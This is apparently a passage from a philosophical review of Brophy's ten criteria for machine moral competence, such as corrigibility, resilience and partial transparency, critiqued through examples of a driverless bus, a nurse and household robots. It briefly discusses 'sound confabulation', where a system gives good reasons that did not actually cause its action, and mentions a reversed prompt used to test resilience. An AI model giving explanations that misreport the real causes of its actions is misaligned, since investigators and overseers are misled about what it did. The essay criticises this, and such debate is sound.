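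Brophy proposes ten criteria. The first, moral concordance, means that a system's behaviour agrees with widely accepted moral principles, and the ASIMOV scores measure something close to it. Context sensitivity means responding to what matters in a situation, which the model failed to do with the banana. Normative integrity means holding consistently to a set of values. Resilience means withstanding attacks, which the reversed prompt tested. Corrigibility means that people can correct the system, as they can by editing a constitution.

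Metaethical awareness involves respecting that people hold different moral views. Functional autonomy is the ability to work independently within ethical limits. Partial transparency requires some insight into how the system reached a decision, but not a full account. Moral imagination would let the system go beyond the ethics in its training data. Trustworthiness combines several of the other qualities.

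Brophy's approach is attractive because it doesn't require philosophers to agree about moral understanding first. A passenger on a driverless bus, Brophy's main example, wants the bus to stop for pedestrians, and waiting for that agreement would not make her safer. People also rely on guide dogs to stop at kerbs, without asking whether the dogs understand traffic law.

To support the approach, Brophy presents ChatGPT-4o's written answers to imaginary problems that the bus might face. These answers show how well a model can write about driving a bus, but not how well it can drive one. He also acknowledges that several of his criteria are hard to measure in open-ended conditions and that current tools cannot guarantee moral competence. He offers the criteria partly as goals for future systems, so a transport authority cannot yet use them to decide whether to allow the bus on the road.

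The approach also removes one reason to expect good behaviour in untested situations. If a nurse understands why she must not leave a frail patient alone on the stairs, her manager can expect her to be equally careful beside a swimming pool. A robot that merely behaves well on stairs has to be tested at the pool too. This matters little for the factory arm, because an engineer can work out from the circuit what it will do, but it matters much more for a model with billions of parameters in a house full of unfamiliar things.

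Brophy's treatment of explanations has a similar drawback. He accepts "sound confabulation", in which a system gives good reasons for an action even if those reasons did not produce it. Such an explanation can help people decide whether the action was acceptable. But if a robot knocks someone down, an investigator needs to know what caused it to move, and a sound confabulation could lead her to repair the wrong part.

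Brophy sets aside moral agency and responsibility, though he suggests that designers, companies and regulators probably share the blame. He therefore has no answer for someone who agrees with Purves and his co-authors that certain decisions, such as whom to kill, require an agent who can act for the right reasons. His criteria would be easier to accept for a robot that doesn't make such decisions, like one that clears tables.

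Dennett's phrase may also separate competence from comprehension more sharply than Dennett did. He thought that comprehension comes in degrees and is built up from competences. On that view, a system that met all ten of Brophy's criteria, including moral imagination, would have so many of the relevant competences that it would be odd to say it understood nothing. Brophy's assumption that language models have no moral understanding would then be weakest for the systems that best met his criteria.
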